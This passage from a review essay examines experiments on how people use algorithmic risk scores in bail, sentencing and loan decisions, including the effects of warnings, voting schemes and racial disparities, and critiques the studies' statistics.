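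The evidence that estimating first makes people more accurate is therefore weak. The fairness argument for it depends on one experiment, because Fogliato and colleagues found no racial difference in how people used the tool, so there was no gap for estimating first to narrow. Estimating first also takes longer. Workers who answered twice spent an average of 14.9 minutes on the 40 cases, compared with 11.4 minutes for the others.

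### A percentage or a prediction

The form of the advice may matter as well as its timing. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' 2019 experiment displayed a yes-or-no prediction, and the few answers that people changed mostly moved into agreement with it. Fogliato and colleagues showed only a percentage. Workers who answered before seeing it then changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no predictions, but their agreement with the tool, counting anything above 50% as a "yes", rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. This implies that about a third of the changes moved out of agreement with the tool.

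The workers may have read the percentages differently than the researchers did. A worker who sees 45% may find it alarming and switch to predicting an arrest, although the number means that no arrest is slightly more likely. The workers also treated their own estimates this way, predicting an arrest in 44% of the cases where they had put the chance at 40% to 49%. Overall, they predicted an arrest for 59% of the people they judged, while the tool's percentage was above 50% for only about 30%.

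Fogliato and colleagues think that also displaying the tool's yes-or-no prediction might have prevented some of this. But their experiment and the 2019 one used different tools and defendants, so a firm answer would require randomly assigning people to the two displays in a single study.

### Wisconsin's warning

Wisconsin's Supreme Court tried to influence how judges use scores by adding a written warning. *State v. Loomis*, decided in 2016, concerned a man who had pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment. The court let judges keep using COMPAS but required such reports to carry five cautions:

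- The formula is a trade secret, so no one can disclose how it produces the scores.
- The scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify particular high-risk individuals.
- The tool uses a national sample, and no study had validated it on Wisconsin's population.
- Studies have questioned whether it disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk.
- Its developers designed it to help the Department of Corrections with decisions after sentencing.

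The court also told judges to exercise discretion in assessing each defendant's score. Green and Chen object that this assumes judges can recognize poor predictions, which their participants could not reliably do. In their shorter summary of the work, they warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which institutions adopt algorithms to improve people's decisions and then ask the same people to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

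Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience. The participants judged 50 past cases whose outcomes the researchers knew. The warnings changed participants' estimates of the chance of reoffending, and their confidence, but had no effect on whether they granted bail. The warnings also did not make them better at identifying the defendants who reoffended within two years.

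Engel and Grgić-Hlača tried several variations, but bail decisions still did not respond to the warnings. They rewrote the warnings in plain language, told participants how inaccurate the machine's predictions were, showed the prediction from the start instead of asking for an unaided decision first, and included more defendants who had committed violent crimes.

Only a much stronger intervention, which combined feedback and payment for correct answers with striking graphical warnings, had a clear effect. Participants followed the advice less often, but they did so in the cases where it was closer to the truth. Vaccaro and Waldo had also tried a warning, a single sentence about the possible effect on minorities. Workers who saw it with the score were right 53.5% of the time, compared with 51.0% for those who saw the score without it, but the difference was not significant.

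It is unsurprising that a general warning fails to improve predictions, since it is the same for every defendant and doesn't indicate which scores are wrong. It can only change how willing people are to depart from scores in general, and extra departures lower accuracy if most of them are wrong, as they were in the 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues.

The Wisconsin court had purposes besides accuracy, however, and these experiments do not test all of them. Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants decided about bail, but *Loomis* concerned sentencing, where a judge could respond to the cautions by giving risk less weight relative to the gravity of the crime. A judge may also take a caution from the state's highest court more seriously than a paid volunteer takes one shown on a screen.

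### Voting instead of advising

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose hiding the machine's prediction from people entirely. A person and the machine each make a yes-or-no prediction independently. If they agree, their shared answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without advice, and that answer is final. This is a majority vote among two people and a machine, with the second person consulted only to break ties.

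Suppose that people are right 60% of the time, the tool is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 defendants, the first person and the tool are both right about 42 and both wrong about 12. They disagree about the other 46, with the person right about 18 of them and the tool right about 28. The second person gets 60% of those 46 right, or 27.6, which brings the total to 69.6. In general, if *h* is the accuracy of each person and *a* is the accuracy of the tool,

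accuracy of the vote = ha + h × [h(1 − a) + (1 − h)a]

The first term covers the cases where the first person and the tool are both right. The second covers the cases where they disagree, which the second person resolves correctly with probability *h*.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues measured how people use advice in ten datasets, most of them on other tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting false headlines. When people disagreed with the machine, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own 80% of the time if it was wrong. Applied to the same 100 defendants, those rates give 42 + 0.8 × 18 + 0.34 × 28, or about 65.9 correct answers. The vote does better than advice because people stick to their first answers, and the second person has no earlier answer to stick to.

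Simply following the tool would have done slightly better than either, with 70 correct answers. Under the assumptions of the example, the vote beats an unaided person whenever the tool is right more than half the time. It beats the tool only if

a / (1 − a) < [h / (1 − h)]²

The square appears because the vote overrules the tool only when both people disagree with it, and two people who agree are more likely to be right than one. If each person is right 60% of the time, the vote is more accurate than the tool only when the tool's accuracy is below about 69%. If each person were right 65% of the time, the vote would be right 74% of the time, compared with 70% for the tool.

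Berger and colleagues applied the method to Fogliato and colleagues' data. They took the first yes-or-no answers of workers who had answered before seeing the score, and simulated the vote for every possible pair who had judged the same offender. The vote was 5.8 percentage points more accurate than the answers workers gave after seeing the tool's percentage. Fogliato and colleagues report that those answers were 57.6% accurate, so the vote was probably right about 63% of the time. The tool was right about 67% of the time. By the formula above, people would have to be right about 59% of the time on their own for the vote to beat a tool that accurate.

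The benefit depended heavily on how accurate the people were. When the first person came from the least accurate third of the workers, the vote was 11.5 points better than advice, compared with 3.2 points for the middle third and a negligible 0.4 points for the most accurate third. In the five datasets where the same people had judged cases with and without advice, Berger and colleagues also found that an accurate second person improved the results considerably, while a poor one could make the vote worse than advice. They suggest reserving the most skilled people for ties.

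The method can fail when people are barely better than chance. In one dataset, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the machine 87%. People who saw the machine's predictions and were told how accurate it was did about six points better than the vote, because a second person who is nearly guessing often votes against the machine when it is right. The method can also fail when the same fact in a defendant's record misleads both the person and the tool, because they then agree on the wrong answer and no one calls in a second person. This could easily happen in predicting reoffending, where both rely on much the same record.

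The vote also used more human labor in this comparison. In the reoffending data, it needed a second person in 38% of cases, while the advised workers each decided alone. A court that adopted the vote would need a second judge about as often, and the first judge would have to decide before seeing any score. The court would also have to choose in advance the percentage at which the tool's score counts as a vote for detention.

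## Whether people weight a score differently by the defendant's race

A risk score can make predictions more accurate on average and still affect Black and white defendants differently. The formula may overstate one group's risk, or the person reading the score may take a high number more seriously when the defendant is Black. Green and Chen call the second problem a "disparate interaction", meaning that people use the same score differently depending on the defendant's group. It could occur even if the formula were fair.

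### The 2018 experiment

Green and Chen tested for disparate interactions in June 2018 with 554 Mechanical Turk workers, about 80% of them white and 7% Black. The 500 defendants, 303 Black and 197 white, came from Justice Department records of people arrested for felonies in large urban counties between 1990 and 2009. Courts had released all of them before trial. Each worker read short descriptions of 25 defendants, including race and gender, and estimated in steps of ten percentage points how likely each was to miss court or be arrested again. Of the workers, 304 also saw a score and 250 did not. Each worker earned $2 plus a bonus of up to $2 that depended on the Brier reward.

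The score came from a statistical model with an AUC of 0.67, similar to the tools courts use. The model used age, type of offense, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, but not race or gender. When Green and Chen checked it against the outcomes, Black and white defendants with the same score had violated the terms of their release at about the same rate, so workers had no statistical reason to treat the same score differently for the two groups.

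Workers who saw no score earned an average reward of 0.756, those who saw one earned 0.786, and relying on the score alone would have earned 0.807. With a 50% estimate as the cutoff, the false positive rates were 17.7%, 14.8% and 10.1%, respectively. Seeing the score improved predictions about equally for both races, closing 58.7% of the gap in reward between workers without the score and the score alone for Black defendants, and 59.7% for white defendants. But workers who saw the score still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants, twice the 9.0% for white defendants.

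Green and Chen then looked at how workers used the score. The table gives their main results, with changes and departures in percentage points.

| Measure | Black defendants | White defendants | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence when the score was below the unaided estimate | About 0.6 | About 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Influence when the score was above it | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Rise in the estimate when the score was above it, averaged by defendant | 7.5 | 6.3 | 0.076 |
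| The same rise, counting every prediction separately | 7.7 | 6.4 | 0.003 |
| Average departure of the final estimate from the score | +2.4 | −0.2 | Below 0.001 |

The score's influence differed by race only when the score was higher than the average estimate of workers who had not seen it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as an effect on high-risk defendants, which is not quite right. A defendant with a score of 20% would meet the condition if unaided workers had estimated the risk at 10%, while one with a score of 60% would not if they had estimated it at 70%.

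### How large the difference is

Suppose that unaided workers put a defendant's risk at 30% on average and the score is 40%. The average estimate of workers who see the score is then

estimate with the score = unaided estimate + influence × (score − unaided estimate)

For a Black defendant this gives 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.10 = 0.368, and for a white defendant 0.30 + 0.54 × 0.10 = 0.354. The score therefore raises the estimated risk by 1.4 percentage points more for the Black defendant than for the white defendant. Green and Chen describe the same difference as a 25.9% stronger influence, which is correct (0.68 divided by 0.54 is 1.259) but sounds much larger.

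The example is typical of the cases that produced the result. When the score was above the unaided estimate, the gap averaged 11 points for defendants of both races. Green and Chen grouped the defendants by the size of this gap and found that the score's influence differed significantly by race only where the gap was about ten points.

A small difference in average estimates could still matter if decisions depend on a cutoff. Workers could answer only in multiples of ten. If all of them had chosen either 30% or 40%, an average of 36.8% would mean that 68 in 100 chose 40%, and an average of 35.4% would mean that 54 did. With a cutoff of 40% for jail, 14 more workers in 100 would jail the Black defendant. Real judges may not use a cutoff, and the workers in this experiment did not decide whether to release anyone. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes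 Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports a later experiment in which participants did make that decision. A change in how they weighed risk raised the racial disparity in simulated detention by 1.9%.

The last row of the table shows a larger racial difference, but it is harder to interpret. Workers went above the score in 30.0% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22.0% of those about white defendants. They went below it in 29.2% and 37.2%, and matched it equally often for both. This shows that people who have a score in front of them still lean toward harsher estimates for Black defendants. It does not show that the score caused this, because they might have leaned further without it. Rearranging the formula for influence gives

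estimate with the score − score = (1 − influence) × (unaided estimate − score)

Average influence in the experiment was 0.61, so if influence had been the same for every defendant, people would have kept 39% of their original distance from the score. The remaining racial difference of 2.6 points would then imply an original difference of nearly 7 points, and showing the score would have reduced the disparity. This calculation is rough because influence did vary by race in some cases. But the direction of people's departures from the score is not enough on its own to establish that showing scores makes racial disparities worse.

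### Two routes to a disparity

A disparate interaction can arise in two ways. People may react to race itself, for example by finding a high score more believable when the defendant is Black. They may also double-count facts that are more common among Black defendants. Suppose a man's five convictions have already raised his score to 40%. A worker who sees the score, notices the convictions and answers 50% has counted them twice. This would be a mistake for a white defendant too, but it would affect Black defendants more often. In Green and Chen's sample, 41% of Black defendants had an earlier conviction, compared with 27% of white defendants, and 33% had missed court before, compared with 19%.

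Green and Chen used regressions to separate reactions to race from reactions to defendants' records and charges. When the score was above the unaided estimate, it had more influence for Black defendants even after the regression accounted for their records and charges, which suggests a direct reaction to race. It also had more influence for defendants with more convictions and for those facing a violent charge. Workers were more likely to go above the score for defendants who were younger, faced violent charges, had more arrests or convictions, or had missed an earlier court date. But once the regression included these facts, the defendant's race had no significant relationship with departures from the score.

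The evidence for double-counting is therefore stronger than the evidence that people react directly to race, which comes from only one of the two measures. That result also depends on the regression fully accounting for other differences between the Black and white defendants, who were real people with different histories.

Some workers might have raised their estimates for Black defendants because they believed police arrest Black people more readily. Green and Chen doubt that this was important, since no one mentioned it when describing their approach in the exit survey. Raising estimates for this reason would also have been another form of double-counting, because the model was trained on actual arrests.

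Removing race from the page could reduce direct reactions to race but would leave the criminal record there for people to count a second time. Explaining what the score already includes might reduce this double-counting, which is one reason Green and Chen included an explanation format in their 2019 follow-up, but the racial difference remained.

### Whether the result could be due to chance

Before the 2018 experiment, Green and Chen predicted that workers would disproportionately raise their estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. On the influence measure, only the prediction about Black defendants held (p = 0.02).

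That is moderate evidence, and it weakens after correcting for the number of comparisons. A common correction divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. The result just passes the 2.5% threshold for two tests, one for scores above the unaided estimate and one for scores below it, but fails the 1.7% threshold that applies if the size of the rise in percentage points counts as a third test. The plausible range for the difference in influence was also wide, from 0.02 to 0.25. With a 30% estimate and a 40% score, that is 0.2 to 2.5 percentage points.

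The p-value of 0.003 is less convincing than it looks because it treats every prediction as independent evidence. Each worker made 25 predictions, and about 15 workers who saw the score judged each defendant, so one especially harsh worker or one especially alarming description can shift many predictions together. Averaging by defendant deals with part of this problem and gives a p-value of 0.076.

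The 2019 follow-up makes chance a less likely explanation. When the plain score was above the unaided estimate, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants (p = 0.001). In the same example, the average estimates would be 35.0% for a Black defendant and 31.2% for a white one. The difference was in the same direction in all five formats and significant in three. When the score was below the unaided estimate, it lowered estimates more for white defendants in every format, but this difference was significant only when workers made their own estimate first.

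The same researchers ran both experiments, however, on the same website and with defendants from the same records. The racial gap in earlier convictions was also wider in the second sample, where Black defendants averaged 2.8 and white defendants 1.3, compared with 2.3 and 1.5 in the first. That gave double-counting more opportunity to produce a disparity. Green and Chen's results for the follow-up do not separate double-counting from a reaction to race itself, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the larger gap.

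In a short summary of both experiments, Green and Chen write that disparate interactions appeared in all settings. But they could test for these interactions only among criminal defendants, because the loan records in the follow-up did not include the applicants' race.

### An independent test

Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same effect in 2021 and did not find it. They first measured the tool's influence by comparing each worker's initial and revised estimates, using only workers who had answered before seeing the tool's percentage. They then compared all workers' average estimates for the same offender with and without the tool. By both methods, the tool's influence was about the same for Black and white offenders, including when its percentage was higher than the unaided estimate.

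This failure to replicate is informative but not decisive, because Fogliato and colleagues reported only whether each difference passed their strict 0.1% significance threshold. The 2018 result, with a p-value of 0.02, would not have passed it either, so their data could contain a difference of that size that they didn't report.

The task also gave people less reason to adjust for race. Green and Chen's model excluded race, but Fogliato and colleagues included it because versions without it overstated the risk of white offenders relative to Black ones. They told workers that the tool had all the information in the descriptions, including race. They also used a chart to explain that its percentages matched actual arrest rates, and the workers had practiced with feedback. Any of these differences might have prevented a disparate interaction, but we can't tell from the experiment which one did,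 if any.

Errors still differed greatly by race. Among people who were not arrested again, workers who saw the tool's percentage wrongly predicted an arrest for 60.7% of Black offenders and 46.5% of white offenders. The tool's false positive rates were roughly 35% and 13%. Such differences can arise even if no one weights the score differently by race. In the Pennsylvania records, 51% of Black offenders and 37% of white offenders had a new arrest, so even an accurate tool would give high scores to a larger share of Black offenders, including many who were not arrested again. The workers' percentage estimates overstated risk more for white offenders than for Black offenders. A court could not tell from false positive rates alone whether its judges weighted scores differently by race.

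The wider literature is also inconclusive. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2024 systematic review of 21 articles that found little evidence of disparate impact by race or ethnicity, but also found few high-quality studies.

### How people learn the defendant's race

These experiments gave the defendant's race as a single word in a written description. Green and Chen suggest that racial differences in how people use the score could be larger in a courtroom, where judges see the defendant and know their name. They cite research in which judges were harsher toward defendants with darker skin.

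In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Mallari, Tan and colleagues (2020) tested whether making race more noticeable changes predictions, but they didn't show anyone a score. In their first study, 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers each judged 50 of the Broward County defendants from the 2018 Dartmouth experiment. Some descriptions included a race label, some a photograph, some both and some neither. The photographs showed other people of the same age, race and gender as the defendants, but the workers learned this only afterwards.

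Neither the label nor the photograph made a significant difference by itself. Together they reduced the share of defendants predicted to reoffend from 54.7% to 53.1%. The change came mainly from women, whose predictions of reoffending for Black defendants fell from 63.3% to 59.2%. Men's predictions did not change significantly. Across all workers, the false positive rate for Black defendants fell from 48.6% to 44.7%, while the false negative rate rose from 28.3% to 30.0%, so overall accuracy stayed about the same.

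The Black and white defendants in that study had different records, so Mallari and colleagues ran a second study that varied the race attached to each description. Another 1,600 workers each judged 20 descriptions three times, in a mixed series of 60. Each description appeared once with a Black person's photograph and label, once with a white person's, and once with no race and an "image unavailable" icon. Workers predicted reoffending in 54.0% of the Black versions, 55.0% of the white versions and 53.4% of those without race. Again, only women's predictions differed significantly between versions.

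A difference of one percentage point is very small, and it was detectable only because the workers made 96,000 predictions. The two studies also found different effects of showing race. Adding a label and photograph lowered predictions of reoffending in the first study, but in the second, the versions without race had the lowest rate of such predictions. Mallari and colleagues suggest that photographs may make people think of defendants as human beings, and that this may have carried over to the descriptions without photographs. The icon could also have affected the answers.

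These results do not support the idea that noticing a defendant is Black generally makes online workers predict more crime. But workers who notice race in an online study may also be careful not to appear prejudiced, and judges in court could behave differently. The results also do not rule out a disparate interaction, in which people judge a description the same way regardless of race but react differently to a high score. Mallari and colleagues' second design could test this if each description included a score. The Black and white versions would have identical records, so double-counting could not explain any difference between them.

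### Showing people that the advice may be biased

If people use scores unequally, a warning about racial bias might make them more careful. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 Americans recruited through Prolific, 12 each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Participants read about people convicted of crimes, saw a photograph of each, and decided whether to grant parole.

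Daish and colleagues based the cases on the Broward County records but copied each criminal history across race and sex. Black and white candidates therefore had equally serious records and were equally likely to have reoffended. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation to grant or deny parole, and 32 with a recommendation and a "fairness explanation", with the order of the three conditions varied. The fairness explanation was a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased by race, in which direction, and which facts contributed to the bias.

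Daish and colleagues did not use an actual AI. They balanced the recommendations so that exactly half were right, and generated the charts from random numbers. This prevented participants from becoming fairer simply by copying fair advice, but it also made the advice useless. When asked about the charts, participants correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

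Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. To measure fairness, Daish and colleagues calculated the gap between each participant's accuracy for Black and white candidates, regardless of which was higher, and averaged the gaps across participants. They did the same for men and women. The gaps were much smaller when participants saw the charts than when they decided unaided, and the reductions were statistically significant. Daish and colleagues conclude that the fairness explanations reduced bias.

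A simpler explanation is the number of decisions each person made. In the unaided condition, each person judged only four Black and four white candidates, so an unbiased person who got three right in one group and two in the other would show a gap of 25 percentage points. Such chance gaps tend to shrink as the number of cases grows. The last column of the table shows the average gap to expect from unbiased people who are right 60% of the time.

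| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| Recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Recommendation and fairness chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

The observed gaps are no larger than chance would produce, and they shrink as chance gaps would. Other measures have the same problem. The average racial gap in false positive rates fell from 39.6 points without advice to 17.0 with the charts, but the unaided figure came from two non-reoffenders of each race per participant, so a participant's rate for each race could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

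Daish and colleagues considered this possibility and report that a simulation before the experiment found no significant effect from the different numbers of decisions. That result is hard to reconcile with the figures in the table, which follow from the number of cases and the participants' accuracy.

The charts reportedly also helped people deny parole more accurately. The share of denials that went to people who reoffended rose from 45% without advice to 63% with the charts. But half of the candidates had reoffended, and participants were right about 60% of the time, so more than half of all unaided denials must have been correct. The 45% is an average of individual participants' rates, and it may be low because some participants denied parole to very few people or to no one, which would happen more often with 8 decisions than with 32.

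The charts may still have had some effect, but this design cannot isolate it. The comparison would have been fair if participants had made the same number of decisions in each condition. Daish and colleagues could also have kept track of which group each participant favored. Chance differences in opposite directions would then have canceled out across the 48 people, leaving any bias they shared.

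## Whether seeing a score changes how much risk counts in the decision

Seeing a risk score could change a judge's decision in two ways. It could change the judge's estimate of the risk, or it could change how much weight the judge gives that risk relative to other considerations, such as the defendant's liberty, their chance to prepare a defense and the hardship that jail would cause their family.

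Suppose a judge thinks one defendant has a 30% chance of missing court or being arrested again, and another has a 60% chance. The first faces a serious charge and the second has a job and two children, so without scores the judge might set the same bail for both. Seeing scores of 30% and 60% would give the judge no new information, but it may make the difference in risk harder to set aside. The judge may then give risk more weight, releasing the first defendant and jailing the second.

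### Separating the estimate from the decision

In May 2020, Green and Chen tested whether seeing a score changes how much risk counts in the decision, using 2,140 Mechanical Turk workers. They published the results in 2021. They needed an unusual design because the same change in decisions can have different causes. If people who see a score jail more defendants, they may have raised their estimates of the risk, or they may have become less willing to accept it. Green and Chen worried about separating these causes by asking everyone for both an estimate and a decision, because writing down a percentage would make people think about risk whether or not they saw a score.

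Green and Chen therefore gave the two tasks to different workers. About a quarter estimated risk and the rest made decisions, and about half of each group saw a score. The researchers then matched each decision with the average estimate that other workers had given for the same person under the same condition. For example, for a decision made with the score, they used the average estimate of workers who had also seen it, typically about 18 people.

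In the bail task, 1,040 workers considered 300 real defendants and either estimated their risk or decided whether to release them. The other 1,100 workers considered 300 applicants for government home-improvement loans. These loans are meant for people with low incomes who can't get affordable loans from banks, so the lender has to accept some risk of default. The applicants were really customers of a private lending company. The scores were percentages, with no recommendation, and all workers read in the instructions that considerations other than risk also mattered.

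The table shows the share of workers who would make the harsher decision at each level of estimated risk, according to Green and Chen's statistical model.

| Estimated risk | Detain, no score | Detain, score shown | Reject loan, no score | Reject loan, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
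| 50% | 56.4% | 61.1% | 23.9% | 45.8% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |
| 80% | 88.5% | 95.4% | 65.0% | 85.2% |

In the example above, the score would lower the first defendant's chance of detention from 28% to 22% and raise the second's from 70% to 79%, even though nobody's estimate of their risk had changed.

The bail figures come from a logistic regression, which gives two equations:

log odds of detention without the score = −2.74 + 0.60r

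log odds of detention with the score = −3.88 + 0.87r

The odds of detention are the chance of detention divided by the chance of release. Each additional ten percentage points of estimated risk multiplied these odds by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. Showing the score made detention less likely when the estimated risk was below about 42% and more likely when it was above that level.

The loan results were different. At every level of estimated risk, workers who saw the score had about twice the odds of rejecting an applicant as workers who didn't. Unaided workers put the average chance of default at 38.5%, while those who saw the score put it at 24.3%, much closer to the 15.3% of applicants who actually defaulted. These lower estimates should have reduced rejections, but the greater tendency to reject at each level of risk offset them. The rejection rate went from 22.1% to 23.1%,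 a difference that was not statistically significant. In a simulation with a larger set of applicants, Green and Chen estimated that workers would have rejected 14.9% if the score had changed only their estimates of risk, compared with 23.2% when it also changed how they used those estimates.

The workers did not seem to notice these effects. In both tasks, those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not. When Green and Chen asked workers to divide 100 points among the aims of a bail decision, those who had seen the score gave 29.9 points to keeping dangerous people off the streets and 26.7 to freedom, while those who had not seen it gave 30.9 and 25.8. These differences were not significant.

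### The effect on racial disparity

Showing the score reduced the average detention rate from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants and from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants. Green and Chen report that the overall gap between the races grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points, although the averages for each race imply a smaller increase, from 9.0 to 9.6.

These figures combine the score's effect on estimates with its effect on decisions. To separate them, Green and Chen used the experiment to model how workers estimated risk and made decisions, then applied the models to 4,375 other defendants. The racial gap in detention was 7.5 points with both effects included, about a third larger than the 5.6 points it would have been if the score had changed only the estimates.

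The gap grew because the change in decisions lowered detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants. One likely reason is that workers gave Black defendants higher risk estimates on average, so fewer of them were in the range where the score made detention less likely. The simulated decisions also became more accurate at predicting who would violate the terms of release, from 57.7% to 60.4%, and the false positive rate fell from 27.4% to 24.2%. Green and Chen emphasize the wider disparity, but someone more concerned with how many Black defendants are in jail could reasonably call the result an improvement.

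The 1.9-point increase is also less certain than its p-value of below 0.001 suggests, because that value comes from repeating the simulation 1,000 times and does not account for uncertainty in the models themselves. The models also allowed the score to change how workers reacted to a defendant's race, age and record, as well as how they used the estimated risk. Some of the increase may therefore be a disparate interaction rather than a general increase in the weight of risk.

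### Other explanations

Detention rates in the bail task could have risen more steeply with risk even if no one gave risk more weight. Workers' risk estimates for the same defendant varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and seeing the same score may have brought them closer together. Suppose every worker detains anyone whose risk they put above 45%, with or without a score. If the estimates for one defendant follow a bell curve with an average of 30% and that standard deviation, about 25% of workers will detain him. If the score reduces the standard deviation to 15 points, only 16% will. For a defendant whose estimates average 60%, the share rises from 75% to 84%. These changes are close to what the experiment found.

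Green and Chen report only a single average for the spread of estimates, so it is unclear whether the score reduced that spread. They consider a related possibility, that the score made people more confident in their estimates. They found no significant difference in confidence, and they argue that even if there were one, the effect would be equivalent, because estimated risk would still have more influence on who goes to jail. That is true for the defendants, but if the score only reduced disagreement about the facts, it would be misleading to say it changed anyone's values.

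Reduced disagreement cannot explain the loan results, because it would have made rejection less likely for low-risk applicants. Perhaps workers who made loan decisions gave the score less attention than workers who made predictions, who earned a bonus for accuracy. The deciders would then have thought the applicants riskier than Green and Chen assumed. Green and Chen reject this explanation because almost half of the applicants whose estimated risk fell when predictors saw the score were rejected more often when deciders saw it. They argue that the score would have had to raise the deciders' risk estimates for these applicants while lowering the predictors'.

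This argument is weaker than it seems because, if the deciders had ignored the score completely, chance alone would have raised the rejection rate for about half the applicants. They did give the score some weight, since applicants whose estimated risk fell the most tended to have the most favorable changes in rejection. The loan result may therefore reflect both greater caution and weaker use of the score, but the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

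### Blame against risk

Risk may compete more directly with other considerations at sentencing, where an offender can deserve more blame but pose less danger. *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (Starr, 2014) reports an experiment on how a score affects sentencing in such a case. Starr, a law professor who opposes using scores based on poverty or gender in sentencing, asked 83 criminal law students to sentence two fictional men for stealing $100,000 worth of jewelry. Each man had one earlier conviction, for underage drinking.

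Robert was a married, college-educated executive at a chain of jewelry stores. Worried about paying for his daughters' education, he stole jewels from the stores over a long period and replaced them with fakes. William was a 21-year-old unemployed alcoholic who had dropped out of high school and had siblings in prison. He was looking for work at a mall when he saw an open display case and grabbed what he could. Students who cared most about blame had a reason to punish Robert more for his planning and deception, while those who cared most about future crime had a reason to punish William more.

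The students could choose any sentence from 0 to 20 years, and Starr did not tell them which purposes of punishment to prioritize. They all read the same facts, but about half also read that a risk instrument rated Robert "low risk" and William "moderate-to-high risk".

| Longer sentence for | No score (43 students) | Score shown (40 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Robert | 17 | 8 |
| Neither | 13 | 9 |
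| William | 13 | 23 |

The share of participants who gave William the longer sentence rose from 30% without the score to 58% with it. William's average sentence was about 0.8 years longer with the score, and Robert's was about 0.9 years shorter. William's sentence therefore rose by 1.67 years relative to Robert's, about a third of the average sentence of five years. This relative change was statistically significant, although the reduction in Robert's sentence alone was not.

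Starr suggests several ways a score could produce such a shift. Judges know that crime is difficult to predict, so they may discount their own guesses but trust a number that looks scientific. The score may also remind them that the state expects them to consider risk. Elected judges have a further reason to follow it, since leniency is easier to defend politically when the score is low than when it is high.

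However, the experiment cannot show that the students gave risk more weight. They may have learned from the score that William was more dangerous, or Robert less so, than they had thought. Green and Chen raise this objection, and they tried to address it by separating estimates of risk from decisions. The objection also applies to *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), in which judges sentenced fictional defendants with and without a score.

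Starr acknowledges that the study was small, that students may be more suggestible than experienced judges, and that a real case has much more evidence and far higher stakes. Using only one pair of cases is another serious limitation. The students read the two cases together, which may have made the contrast between "low" and "moderate-to-high" especially noticeable. A judge who sentences one person at a time would not have that comparison.

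### Who responds to information about risk

If risk information affects sentences by changing how much risk counts, its effect should depend on what people think punishment is for. *Variabilité interindividuelle dans l’usage de l’expertise sur le risque de récidive* (Niang, 2020) describes two French experiments on this question. They used the conclusions of psychological and psychiatric experts instead of a computed score. Lay people's views matter directly in France because jurors and judges decide sentences together in the court that tries most serious crimes.

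In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with different purposes of punishment, including incapacitation (preventing an offender from doing further harm). They then read about a man who had killed his partner, and they proposed a sentence. Next they read that experts considered his risk of reoffending either low or high, and they proposed a sentence again.

Overall, the level of risk had no significant effect on the final sentence. But participants who strongly favored incapacitation gave harsher sentences when the experts called the risk high. Support for deterrence made no such difference, though Niang had expected it to.

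People who strongly favored retribution also gave harsher sentences after the high-risk report, but only when asked for the longest sentence they would accept. Niang suggests a link to limited retributivism, the view that a sentence should be both deserved and useful. On that view, blame could set the range of acceptable sentences and risk could influence the choice within it. But the study compared several purposes of punishment across three questions about the sentence, so one unexpected result could easily be due to chance.

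The reports' descriptions of the man's self-control may also explain, more simply, the lack of an overall effect. The low-risk report described him as able to control his emotions, while the high-risk report suggested that he had difficulty doing so. Participants who read the high-risk report may therefore have found him more dangerous, which would have favored a harsher sentence, but also less to blame, which would have favored a more lenient one.

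Niang's later talk, *Expertise de l’accusé et détermination de la peine* (2020), reports that the experts' conclusion also affected what participants wanted to achieve in this particular case. A high-risk report increased both their desire to punish the man, which was associated with longer sentences, and their desire to rehabilitate him, which was associated with shorter ones. This is more direct evidence that information about risk changes people's aims. But the researchers did not assign those aims at random, so the link between the aims and the sentences could have another cause.

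The second experiment varied whether the offender had a criminal record. The report had a stronger effect when the offender had no record, perhaps because a record already suggests a higher risk and the experts' opinion then adds less. Participants' general views on punishment did not predict who responded to the report, so the finding that people who favor incapacitation respond most rests on the first experiment alone.

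Prompting people to consider a particular aim of punishment gives a stronger test than asking them about their aims. *The effect of neuroscientific evidence on sentencing* (2022) used this approach with testimony about the brain and a defendant's violent behavior. Participants proposed a sentence before and after reading the testimony. Average sentences fell by about 4% among the 198 people prompted to think of prison as retribution, but rose by about 6% among the 197 prompted to think of public safety and by about 5% among the 198 prompted to think of rehabilitation. The testimony was not a risk score, but the results show that the same information can lengthen or shorten a sentence depending on the purpose of the sentence. An average effect near zero can therefore combine longer sentences for some defendants with shorter sentences for others.

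### An unchosen change of policy

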